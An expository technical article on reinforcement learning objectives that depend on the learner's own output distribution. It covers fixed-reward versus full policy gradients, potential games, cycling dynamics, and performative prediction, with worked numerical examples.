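# Training objectives that depend on the learner's own output distribution

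## What does it mean for an objective to depend on the learner's own outputs?

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions with a number called a reward and makes the system more likely to repeat actions that scored highly. In the usual setting, the scoring rule stays fixed while the system learns, so a correct answer to a sum receives 1 at both the start and end of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes the standard reward as a static part of the environment that the learner's designer cannot change.

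Under some objectives, the value of an output depends on what else the learner tends to produce. If a model earns a bonus for giving an unusual answer, the bonus shrinks as the model gives that answer more often. If a navigation app recommends the same quiet side street to every driver, the street becomes busy. In such cases, you can't find the best behaviour by scoring outputs one at a time and picking the one with the highest score.

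### The ordinary case

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given the situation. Lambert starts with a thermostat, whose policy might be to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 4 and 8", and the model answers 5 with probability 0.6, 7 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.2. Those probabilities are its output distribution. A checker pays 1 for a prime and 0 for anything else, so the expected reward, the average over the model's own answers, is 0.8. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$,

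$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y).$$

Training has to nudge the model's parameters so that $J$ goes up, and the list of possible responses is far too long to sum over. The way round this is a line of calculus, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use to derive the classic algorithm REINFORCE: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of $J$ therefore becomes an average over sampled responses,

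$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big],$$

and a handful of samples gives an unbiased estimate of it. This is the policy gradient. The number $b$ is a baseline, usually the average reward. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone and cuts the noise. With $b = 0.8$ in the prime-number example, a 5 or a 7 counts as +0.2 and a 6 as −0.8, so the update raises the probability of answers that beat the average and lowers the rest.

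If the model keeps one adjustable score per answer and converts scores to probabilities with the usual softmax function, each score changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average. That gives +0.12 for 5, +0.04 for 7 and −0.16 for 6. The two primes are equally right, but the score for 5 rises three times as much because the model was already three times as likely to give that answer.

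Two more quantities describe the shape of the output distribution. Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability, about 0.33 for a 90/10 split between two answers, and about 0.69 for an even split. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. It equals a coefficient $\beta$ times $\sum_y \pi(y)\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, where $\pi_0$ is the reference. If the reference is evenly split between two answers and the policy moves to 90/10, the penalty is about 0.37$\beta$. The penalty was standard in training on human preferences, but Lambert notes that many adaptations of that code to reasoning tasks now turn it off.

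### Linear objectives and the others

Expected reward is linear in the output distribution because each probability in the formula for $J$ appears once, multiplied by a fixed number. If a fair coin toss decides which of two policies to follow, the expected reward is halfway between theirs. If the answers 5 and 7 both receive a reward of 1, then a model that always answers 5, a model that always answers 7, and any mixture of the two all have an expected reward of 1.

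Suppose instead that we sample two answers from the model and give a reward of 1 if they differ. If the model answers 5 with probability $p$ and 7 otherwise, its average reward is $2p(1-p)$. Always answering 5 or always answering 7 scores 0, a 90/10 split scores 0.18, and an even split scores 0.5, the maximum. Mixing two policies that each score 0 can therefore produce a policy that scores higher than both, which is impossible under a linear objective. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) make the same distinction in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*. They describe ordinary reinforcement learning as maximising a linear function of the answer distribution, whereas a goal such as diversity, which they express as entropy, is a nonlinear function of it.

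Because the objective is linear in the policy's distribution, it always has a maximum at a corner of the set of distributions, where the policy gives the same answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one text has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces only that text. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the optimum of the objective.

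When several answers tie for the highest reward, expected reward is the same however the learner splits its outputs among them, so the training process determines the split. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) prepared a small language model to write solutions to maths problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French in roughly equal shares, then trained it on correctness alone. The model ended up writing mostly in Chinese on a set of grade-school problems and mostly in Spanish on a set of competition problems. Accuracy may have differed slightly between languages, so the ties may not have been exact. Still, the reward did not take language into account, and the prime-number example shows how lopsided updates can make a small lead grow.

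The KL penalty takes the objective out of the linear class. Korbak and colleagues fold the penalty into the reward and get

$$r'_\pi(y) = r(y) + \beta\,(\ln \pi_0(y) - \ln \pi(y)),$$

which falls as the policy makes $y$ more likely. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the reference model splits 70/30 between two equally good answers, the optimum keeps the 70/30 split. So preference training in its classic form already had a distribution-dependent objective, a gentle one with a single known optimum.

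The thermostat fits this account even though its actions change later temperatures, because the physics of the room stays the same whatever the policy. But the relevant distribution is now the occupancy measure, roughly the share of time that the policy spends in each combination of state and action. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) treats standard reinforcement learning over many steps as the case where the objective is linear in this measure. For a model that answers once and stops, the occupancy measure for a given prompt is just the output distribution.

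### Why sampling from one's own policy is not enough

Most reinforcement learning of language models is on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the model learns from responses it generates. Such training depends on the learner's own outputs in a loose sense, because the policy determines which responses get scored. But it doesn't depend on them in the sense that matters here, because the score of a given response stays the same when the policy changes.

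Comparing a response with the model's other responses does not necessarily change the objective either. A common method samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so each answer's learning signal depends on the other answers. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the estimate of the expected-reward gradient stays unbiased when the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. Including the answer itself in the average only shrinks the estimate by the factor $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and the learning rate absorbs this factor. Subtracting the average reduces noise, but the objective is still expected reward, which is linear in the model's output distribution.

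A sharper criterion comes from work on set reinforcement learning, where a single score $f(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ goes to a whole group of sampled outputs. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, count a problem as a new kind only if there is no function $g$, independent of the policy, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}[f(y_1,\dots,y_n)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[g(y)] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

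An objective that scores a group of outputs can still fail the test. If $f$ is the average reward of the group, then setting $g = r$ gives the same objective, so the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning in a form that takes more compute.

The variety objective passes because no fixed $g$ can reproduce it. A model that always answers 5 scores 0, as does one that always answers 7, so $g(5)$ and $g(7)$ would both have to be 0. Every mixture of the two answers would then score 0, but the even mixture scores 0.5.

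The definition needs the words "independent of the policy" because, as Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) observe in *Poly-EPO*, averaging $f$ over the other members of the group always gives a per-output reward. For the variety objective, this gives 5 a reward equal to the current probability of 7. It looks like an ordinary reward and has the right average, but it changes whenever the policy does. Such rewards are still useful. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a smooth nonlinear objective is approximately linear near the current policy, with a reward given by the objective's derivative there. Ordinary algorithms can take a step on that reward, as long as it is recomputed afterwards.

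A nonlinear objective can have the same best policies as a linear one. One example is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, which *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) treats as one case of training for the usefulness of a whole set of responses. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is nonlinear in $p$. On a single question, however, it rises whenever $p$ rises, so the policies that maximise $p$ also maximise pass@k. Davis and Recht find something similar for the popular algorithm GRPO, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. In an idealised version, this amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, which again gives the same best policies on a single question.

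The choice of objective begins to matter when there are several questions and the model has limited capacity. A model that always solves one question and never solves another has the same expected reward, 0.5, as a model that solves each half the time. On pass@2, the first model still scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.75.

### Three routes

An output's reward can depend on the model's other samples. The trainer draws a group of outputs and uses the whole group to compute each one's reward. Kulkarni and colleagues wanted the model to produce solutions in five languages in chosen proportions. Their simplest reward is a language's target share minus its share of the current group. With a target of one fifth each and 10 English solutions in a group of 16, each English solution gets 0.2 − 0.625 = −0.425, while a lone Hindi solution gets about +0.14. If Hindi later becomes too common and English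 too rare, Hindi solutions get negative rewards and English solutions get positive ones. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that this reward, when computed with the policy's true shares instead of the group's, moves the policy in the direction that most steeply reduces the squared distance from the target.

An objective can depend on the learner's own outputs through a population, when many agents act at once and the reward for an action depends on how many others choose it. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of games with very large numbers of identical players, uses the example of choosing where to put a towel on a beach. People like to be near the ice cream stall and dislike crowds, so the reward at a spot is minus the distance to the stall, minus the logarithm of the density of people there. If the beach has only two spots, one at the stall and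 one a unit away, the crowd settles with about 73% of people at the stall and 27% at the other spot. Both spots then give the same reward, so nobody gains by moving.

The crowd is fixed from any one bather's point of view, so that bather's expected reward is linear in their own policy. When everyone follows the same policy, as copies of one model would, the policy determines the crowd and the average reward becomes nonlinear in the policy. It equals the policy's entropy minus the average distance.

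An objective can depend on the learner's own outputs through the way the world responds to a deployed model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes this effect with a distribution map, a function from the deployed model to the data that its deployment produces. A bank that retrains on its loan records is therefore fitting a model to data affected by an earlier model's predictions.

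Whether the linearity test detects this last route depends on what counts as an output. If the bank treated each risk score as an action and measured the error after the customer had reacted, every score might have a fixed expected reward, and Perdomo and colleagues accept that any problem of their kind can be written as reinforcement learning. The dependence appears because the bank learns from records, which change as customers react to its scores. Traffic is harder to treat this way because the travel time on a road depends on how many drivers received the same advice, so no single recommendation has a fixed value.

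### What to ask of each kind

With a fixed reward, the best policy for today's scores is the best policy, full stop. Once the scores move, three questions come apart.

Training can settle at a stable point, which is a policy that is already best for the rewards or data it produces, like the 73/27 split on the beach. There may be one such point or several, and training may cycle without reaching any of them.

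That point is the best one in the beach example, but not in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Laurière and colleagues give for a large population. If a share $c$ of the players cooperate, a cooperator receives $4c-1$ and a defector receives $4c$. A defector always receives exactly 1 more, so the players all end up defecting and receive 0, though they would receive 3 each if all cooperated. The average payoff is $3c$, which is linear in $c$, so someone who could score whole policies would face an ordinary expected-reward problem. The bad outcome comes from learning on the payoffs of single actions as if they were constants, as a fixed-reward gradient does and a full gradient does not.

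Samples limit what a learner can estimate. If a group of 16 solutions contains no Hindi, there is no direct way to reward Hindi, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. Several of their other rewards are biased for any finite group. The bank has a different problem because it sees only the data that resulted from the models it deployed, and has to guess how customers would have responded to a model it never used.

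## Does training reach the best policy or only a stable one?

When rewards depend on the policy, a learner can compute its next update in two ways. It can treat the current rewards as constants, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, or it can account for how the update will change them. The two calculations often lead to different policies, and for some objectives only the first changes the policy at all.

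A small model is enough to show this. Take a finite set of answers, write $p$ for the list of their probabilities, and give answer $i$ the reward

$$r_i(p) = a_i + \sum_j M_{ij}\,p_j.$$

The number $a_i$ is the fixed part of answer $i$'s reward, and $M_{ij}$ is how much that reward rises or falls as answer $j$ becomes more common. In matrix notation the rewards are $r(p) = a + Mp$, and ordinary expected reward is the case $M = 0$.

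### Two gradients

The average reward is

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i\, r_i(p) = a^\top p + p^\top M p.$$

Each probability enters this formula in two places: as the weight on its own answer's reward, and inside the rewards themselves. Differentiating only the weights gives the fixed-reward gradient, $a + Mp$, which is simply the list of current rewards. Differentiating both gives the full gradient,

$$a + (M + M^\top)\,p,$$

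where $M^\top$ is $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. The extra term for answer $i$ is $\sum_j p_j M_{ji}$. It measures what a little more of answer $i$ does to the reward of every answer $j$, weighted by how often the model gives $j$. So the fixed-reward gradient ranks answers by what they earn now, and the full gradient ranks them by what they earn plus their effect on what everything else earns.

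Only the differences between a gradient's entries affect the update. Because the probabilities have to sum to 1, adding the same number to every answer's entry leaves the update unchanged. Subtracting a baseline has no effect for the same reason.

The split holds well beyond the linear model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use the general form, in which a reward $r_\pi(y)$ varies with the policy:

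$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r_\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) + \nabla r_\pi(y)\,\big].$$

The first term is the fixed-reward gradient, and the second is what ordinary policy-gradient methods leave out. Their application is a language model that reasons about a piece of text and then grades it with a digit. The model's prediction is the average digit, weighted by the model's probabilities, and the main part of the reward is minus the squared error of that average. Suppose the right grade is 5 and the model splits its probability evenly between 4 and 1. The prediction is then 2.5, and this part of the reward is −6.25 whichever digit the model samples. The first term can therefore favour one line of reasoning over another, but not a 4 over a 1. The second term favours the 4 because it pushes the average towards 5.

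### A crowded option

Suppose a model recommends one of two options. Option A pays 1 minus the share of recommendations that go to it, and option B always pays 0.5. If A's share is $x$, the average reward is

$$J(x) = x(1-x) + 0.5(1-x) = 0.5 + 0.5x - x^2.$$

Fixed-reward training compares A's reward, $1-x$, with B's reward, 0.5. It raises A's share, $x$, when A's reward is higher and lowers it when A's reward is lower, so it settles at $x = 0.5$, where both rewards and the average are 0.5. Training with the full gradient compares $1-2x$ with 0.5, so it settles at $x = 0.25$, where A's reward is 0.75, B's is 0.5 and the average is 0.5625.

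When A's share is 0.25, moving probability from B to A raises the average reward by 0.25 per unit moved, because A's reward is 0.75 and B's is 0.5. But the move also reduces A's reward for the quarter of recommendations already going there, which lowers the average by 0.25 per unit. The two effects cancel, so the average is at its peak. Fixed-reward training includes only the gain, so if it starts at the optimum, it moves away and stops only after the average reward has fallen by 0.0625. In Laurière and colleagues' terms for large populations, the stable point is a Nash equilibrium and the optimum is a social optimum.

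One remedy is to change the rewards used in training. If the reward for A is $1-2x$ during training, a learner that treats rewards as constants settles at 0.25. The amount $x$ taken off A's reward works like a congestion charge, because it equals the total reward that each recommendation of A takes away from the others. The same method works for any smooth concave objective, meaning one that never curves upwards and so has no inferior local peaks. If each answer's reward is the objective's derivative at the current policy, the stable points are exactly the optima. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) relies on a similar result for decisions over many steps, under which every problem of maximising a concave utility is equivalent to a game with a very large population.

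### Four special cases

In the crowding example, the two gradients lead to different policies, both of them sensible. Four other rewards behave differently, and versions of all four appear in language model training. The table gives each gradient before removing any part that is the same for every answer.

| Reward for answer $i$ | Average reward | Fixed-reward gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
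| Agreement with another sample, $p_i$ | $\sum_j p_j^2$ | $p_i$ | $2p_i$ |
| Rarity, $-\ln p_i$ | Entropy | $-\ln p_i$ | $-\ln p_i - 1$ |
| Win rate against own samples, $\sum_j P_{ij}p_j$ | $1/2$ | $\sum_j P_{ij}p_j$ | 1 for every answer |
| Inverse probability, $r_i/p_i$ | $\sum_j r_j$ | $r_i/p_i$ | 0 for every answer |

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a reward equal to the probability that an independent sample from the same model gives the same answer. In the linear model, $a = 0$ and $M$ is the identity matrix. The full gradient is twice the fixed-reward gradient, so doubling the learning rate on the fixed-reward gradient gives the same update. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time earns rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, for an average of 0.52. Both gradients increase the first answer's lead until it has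 all the probability and the average reward reaches 1. Training therefore maximises the objective as written in this case, but the objective gives the same reward to a wrong majority as to a correct one, a problem discussed in the later section on majority-vote rewards.

Training can miss the optimum even when the two gradients point in the same direction. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) describes a coordination game in which the reward for the first option equals the share of the population choosing it, and the reward for the second is twice the share choosing that one. Everyone would receive 2 if they all chose the second option, but only 1 if they all chose the first. If more than two thirds of the population starts on the first option, that option gives the higher reward, so the population moves towards the worse outcome. The full gradient is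 again double the fixed-reward gradient, so it leads to the same place. Including the learner's effect on rewards removes one source of error, but a learner that follows the gradient from its starting point can still stop at a local optimum that is worse than the best policy.

A trainer can maximise entropy by rewarding each answer with minus the logarithm of its probability. The same calculation works even though this reward isn't linear in $p$. Raising $p_i$ lowers answer $i$'s reward at a rate of $1/p_i$, and the model gives that answer with probability $p_i$, so the extra term is −1. This term is the same for every answer, so it cancels. Davis and Recht use the same cancellation in their analysis of GRPO, where it appears as the fact that $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ averages to zero over the model's own samples.

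A trainer can therefore fold an entropy bonus or a KL penalty into the reward and treat the result as a constant, and the expected update will still be correct. The same cancellation explains why the beach crowd in the previous section settled at the best split. Their dislike of crowds was logarithmic, so their effect on one another was the same at every spot. In the crowding example, however, the extra term is $-x$ for A and 0 for B, so it does not cancel, and the stable point differs from the optimum.

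**Win rate against oneself.** Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) states that these probabilities must satisfy $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$ and $P_{ii} = 1/2$. If both answers in each comparison come from the same policy, every win for one copy is a loss for the other, so the average win rate is always one half. The full gradient has the same entry for every answer, and subtracting that common value leaves zero.

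The fixed-reward gradient still moves the policy. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 in 80% of comparisons and has probability $p$. Answer 1's expected reward is $0.8 - 0.3p$ and answer 2's is $0.5 - 0.3p$. The gap is 0.3 for every $p$, so training moves all the probability to answer 1. The model's win rate against itself would stay at 0.5 throughout training, but the final model would win 65% of the time against a frozen copy of the initial model, if that model split its probability evenly between the two answers.

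**Reward divided by probability.** *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it. The probabilities then cancel in the expected reward, leaving the sum of the outcomes' original rewards. This sum is the same for every policy that gives every outcome some probability. If an outcome's probability reached exactly zero, its reward would drop out of the sum, but the gradient does not reflect this in advance.

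Their method works because it treats the probability in the denominator as a constant when computing the update. In an idealised softmax model, the score of answer $i$ then changes at the rate

$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k,$$

which is zero when each probability is proportional to its reward. Take two answers with rewards of 3 and 1. At an even split, the scaled rewards are 6 and 2, so the first answer gains probability. At 90/10 they are about 3.3 and 10, so it loses probability. At 75/25 both are 4 and the policy stops moving. The average scaled reward is 4 in all three cases. If the software also differentiated the denominator, the expected update would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. A later section covers the experiments with this method on language models.

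Every system of this kind can be described so that its average payoff is flat. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, each type's share of a population grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average, as *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (2018) describes. *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (2025) proves that any such dynamics can be rewritten as a game whose average payoff is always zero. This works because subtracting the current average from every payoff leaves the growth rates unchanged but makes the new average zero for every mix of types. An objective's value can therefore be uninformative about where the updates lead.

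### When the updates climb a hidden objective

Fixed-reward training on inverse-probability rewards always moves toward the same policy, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, even though the written objective is flat. The updates increase a different function, $\sum_i r_i \ln p_i$, whose derivative with respect to $p_i$ is $r_i/p_i$. This function is the log-likelihood of a dataset in which each answer appears in proportion to its reward, so the method is close to ordinary supervised learning on that dataset, which would give the same result.

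In the linear model, a hidden objective exists whenever $M$ is symmetric, that is, whenever $M_{ij} = M_{ji}$ for every pair of answers. It is

$$\Phi(p) = a^\top p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p^\top M p.$$

The hidden objective differs from the average reward $J$ only in its factor of one half on $p^\top M p$. When $M$ is symmetric, the derivative of $p^\top M p$ is $2Mp$, but the fixed-reward gradient contains only $Mp$, so fixed-reward training gives the interaction between answers half the weight it has in $J$. In the crowding example, the hidden objective is $0.5 + 0.5x - 0.5x^2$, which peaks at $x = 0.5$, while $J$ is $0.5 + 0.5x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 0.25$.

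If the fixed part of the reward is zero, $\Phi$ is $J/2$, so fixed-reward training increases the average reward. Biologists have long known this case. *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes* (2019) calls games with a symmetric payoff matrix partnership games, and notes that evolution increases the population's average fitness in them. The agreement reward belongs to this class.

Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, shows that for payoffs that need not be linear, the condition is that the matrix of their derivatives is symmetric. This means that adding people who choose $j$ must affect the payoff to $i$ exactly as much as adding people who choose $i$ affects the payoff to $j$. When this holds, any reasonable process in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster increases the hidden function, which game theorists call a potential, and ends up among the process's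 resting points.

This version of the condition is stricter than it needs to be when the total probability is fixed. Sandholm shows that it is enough for the potential to account for differences between payoffs. For the linear model, that leaves one check for every three answers $i$, $j$ and $k$:

$$M_{ij} + M_{jk} + M_{ki} = M_{ik} + M_{kj} + M_{ji}.$$

With only two possible answers, the condition for a hidden objective holds automatically, so one always exists, but increasing it can lower the average payoff. In the large-population prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the objective that fixed-reward updates increase is the share of defectors, which rises exactly when the average payoff falls.

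Win rates can also pass the check. If each answer has a quality score and $P_{ij}$ is one half plus the difference between the scores of answers $i$ and $j$, both sides of the equation equal 3/2. The hidden objective is then the average quality of the model's answers, which is presumably what someone training on win rates hoped to improve.

Training can still have a hidden objective after another term is added to its loss. Hwang and Hwang combine the agreement reward with a term that pulls the policy towards a smoothed copy of itself, and they treat that copy as a constant too. If the smoothing is symmetric, so that answers $i$ and $j$ pass equal probability to each other when they are equally likely, the combined training still climbs a potential. They prove that every run converges to a single policy in the limit of very small steps.

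### When the updates can cycle

Rock-paper-scissors fails the check. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, one side of the equation comes to 3 and the other to −3. If a policy plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, paper averages 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so training makes paper more common. Scissors then starts to get a positive reward, followed by rock and then paper again. The policy's average reward is zero throughout because it is playing against itself.

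Under the replicator dynamics, the product of the three probabilities stays constant because each probability's growth rate is its reward minus the average, and in this game those rates always add up to zero. The product starts at about 0.031, and an even split would require 0.037, so the policy circles the even split forever without reaching it. If training instead takes finite steps, each multiplying every probability by the exponential of a small multiple of its reward and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the product shrinks at every step and the swings widen. Convergence therefore depends on the update rule as well as the rewards. Sandholm likewise notes that whether a population converges in this game depends on how its members revise their choices.

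Judges' preferences can form loops in which answer 1 usually beats answer 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated training on these preferences can oscillate when the updates are aggressive and most of the data comes from the current model.

Training that fails the check can cycle, but it does not have to. If one answer gets the highest reward against every possible mix of the others, its probability keeps growing relative to theirs, so the policy moves toward that answer whether or not a hidden objective exists.

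### Written objectives and actual updates

Training can optimise something other than the objective as written, even in common methods with no explicit dependence on the policy. One way to train a model to reason is to sample several answers to a question, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on their average. Davis and Recht show that this approximates gradient ascent on the logarithm of the probability $p$ of a correct answer, whereas REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on $p$ itself. Averaging over the correct answers gives each one a weight of roughly $1/p$. A reward of $1/p$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would average exactly 1 for any policy that is ever right, much like the inverse-probability reward. Across many questions, the logarithm puts more weight on the hard ones, because doubling a success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling it from 50% to 100%.

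Sometimes the updates do not follow the gradient of any objective. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examines a case from reinforcement learning over many steps. The usual stated objective discounts a reward $t$ steps into an episode by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. The correct gradient applies the same discount to the learning signal from each step, but many implementations leave it out. Nota and Thomas show that the resulting update is a weighted sum over states of the gradient of each state's value. The weights depend on the policy, but the update treats them as constants.

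This omission separates the fixed-reward gradient from the full one, and it can be tested in the same way. In a problem with two decisions, the first parameter affects the second parameter's update differently from how the second affects the first, so the update is not the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms in a popular code library and found that all the implementations lacked the discount weighting and that only one of the eight papers acknowledged the choice.

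They also construct a case where the shortcut leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter controls the choice between two actions in every state, and the discount factor is 0, so each action is evaluated only by its immediate reward. In the first state, the first action earns 2 more than the second. In the next state, the first action earns 4 less immediately but leads to a total that is 196 higher over the rest of the episode. The first action is therefore better under both the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward, and the undiscounted total. But the update adds the immediate differences, +2 and −4, so it moves towards the second action at every step. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return approaches −99, the lowest values any policy can get.

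## When does retraining on data the model has influenced settle down?

A bank that refits its credit model every year takes the latest loan records as given, just as a learner may treat its current rewards as constants. Most work on whether such retraining settles down starts from the definitions of Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the distribution map.

### A coin that listens to its forecast

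Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the data distribution that follows from deploying it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on a data point $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Retraining solves an easier problem, because it holds the data fixed at whatever the last model produced:

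$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable point is a model that this retraining step returns unchanged. The environment in this set-up has no memory, so it reacts to each model as if that model were the first one deployed (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. Here $\mu$ is the coin's own bias, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the forecast shifts the true probability. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0.

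Suppose $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and the first model has $\theta = 0$, so it forecasts 50% for everyone. The best fit to the resulting data is $\theta = 0.2$. Deploying that model strengthens the bias, so the next fit is 0.24, then 0.248, and the sequence approaches $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. At that stable point the model forecasts 0.75 when $X = 1$, the true chance is also 0.75, and the loss is 0.1875.

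The optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.333, with a loss of 0.1833. There the model forecasts 0.833 when $X=1$, although the true chance is only 0.767. This exaggeration lowers the total loss because squared loss has two parts. The squared gap between the forecast and the true chance rises from 0 to 0.0044, but the coin's variance, $p(1-p)$ for a chance $p$ of heads, falls from 0.1875 to 0.1789 because the more extreme forecast moves $p$ further from one half.

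The two gradients from the previous section differ at $\theta = 0.25$. The gradient with the data held fixed is zero, so retraining no longer changes $\theta$. The full gradient of the loss is −0.1, so a slightly larger $\theta$ would still lower the loss.

The stable point and the optimum can coincide even when the forecast changes the outcome. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a route whose travel time rises when the app predicts a quick trip, because more drivers take it. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain adds 12, but each minute that the forecast adds to the usual 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. Retraining on rainy days moves the forecast from 42 minutes to 36, 39, 37.5 and on towards 38, and a forecast of 38 produces a trip of exactly 38. This stable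 point is also the optimum because the forecast changes the length of the trip but not its unpredictability, so a false forecast would not reduce the error.

You can check whether a model is stable by deploying it once, collecting data and refitting. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that you can't check whether a model is optimal this way, because that requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data it induces. Optimizing directly also requires estimating how the data change with the model, which the section on estimating gradients covers.

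### Why weak influence is enough

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees that retraining converges to a single stable point when

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

The three constants measure different things:

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models differ by a distance $d$ in their parameters, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$ in earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other.
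- $\beta$ is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how fast the gradient of the loss, with respect to the parameters, changes as the data or the parameters move.
- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning the least amount by which it curves upwards in every direction. A high $\gamma$ makes the best fit hard to dislodge.

The proof compares one round of retraining from two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, a distance $d$ apart. Their data distributions are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart, so any candidate model's average gradients on the two distributions differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The model that best fits the data from $\theta'$ has an average gradient of zero on those data (leaving aside models at the edge of the allowed range), so its average gradient on the data from $\theta$ has size at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Under strong convexity, a model whose average gradient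 has size $g$ lies within $g/\gamma$ of the best fit. The two retrained models are therefore at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma = \rho d$ apart.

If $\rho$ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining leaves a stable point unchanged, so each round multiplies a model's distance from that point by at most $\rho$. For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so $\rho$ is 0.2, and the distance shrinks by a factor of five each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. At $\rho = 0.99$, a tenfold reduction is guaranteed only after about 230 rounds.

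Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is violated. Suppose a model outputs a single number between 0 and 1 and is trained under squared loss, and the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. A forecast of 1 produces the outcome 0, so retraining moves the forecast to 0. That produces the outcome 1, so retraining moves it back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable point exists, although ½ is optimal. Retraining fails here because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast across ½ reverses the outcome, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the change in outcome relative to the change in forecast.

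The curvature of the loss matters just as much as the strength of the model's influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues consider a loss proportional to $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, where the outcome $y$ is a small multiple of $\theta$, say $0.01\,\theta$. A stable point exists at $\theta = 0$. But for any fixed nonzero $y$, the loss is linear in $\theta$, so the best fit is at one end of the range. Retraining from any starting point other than 0 therefore alternates between −1 and 1, however weak the influence.

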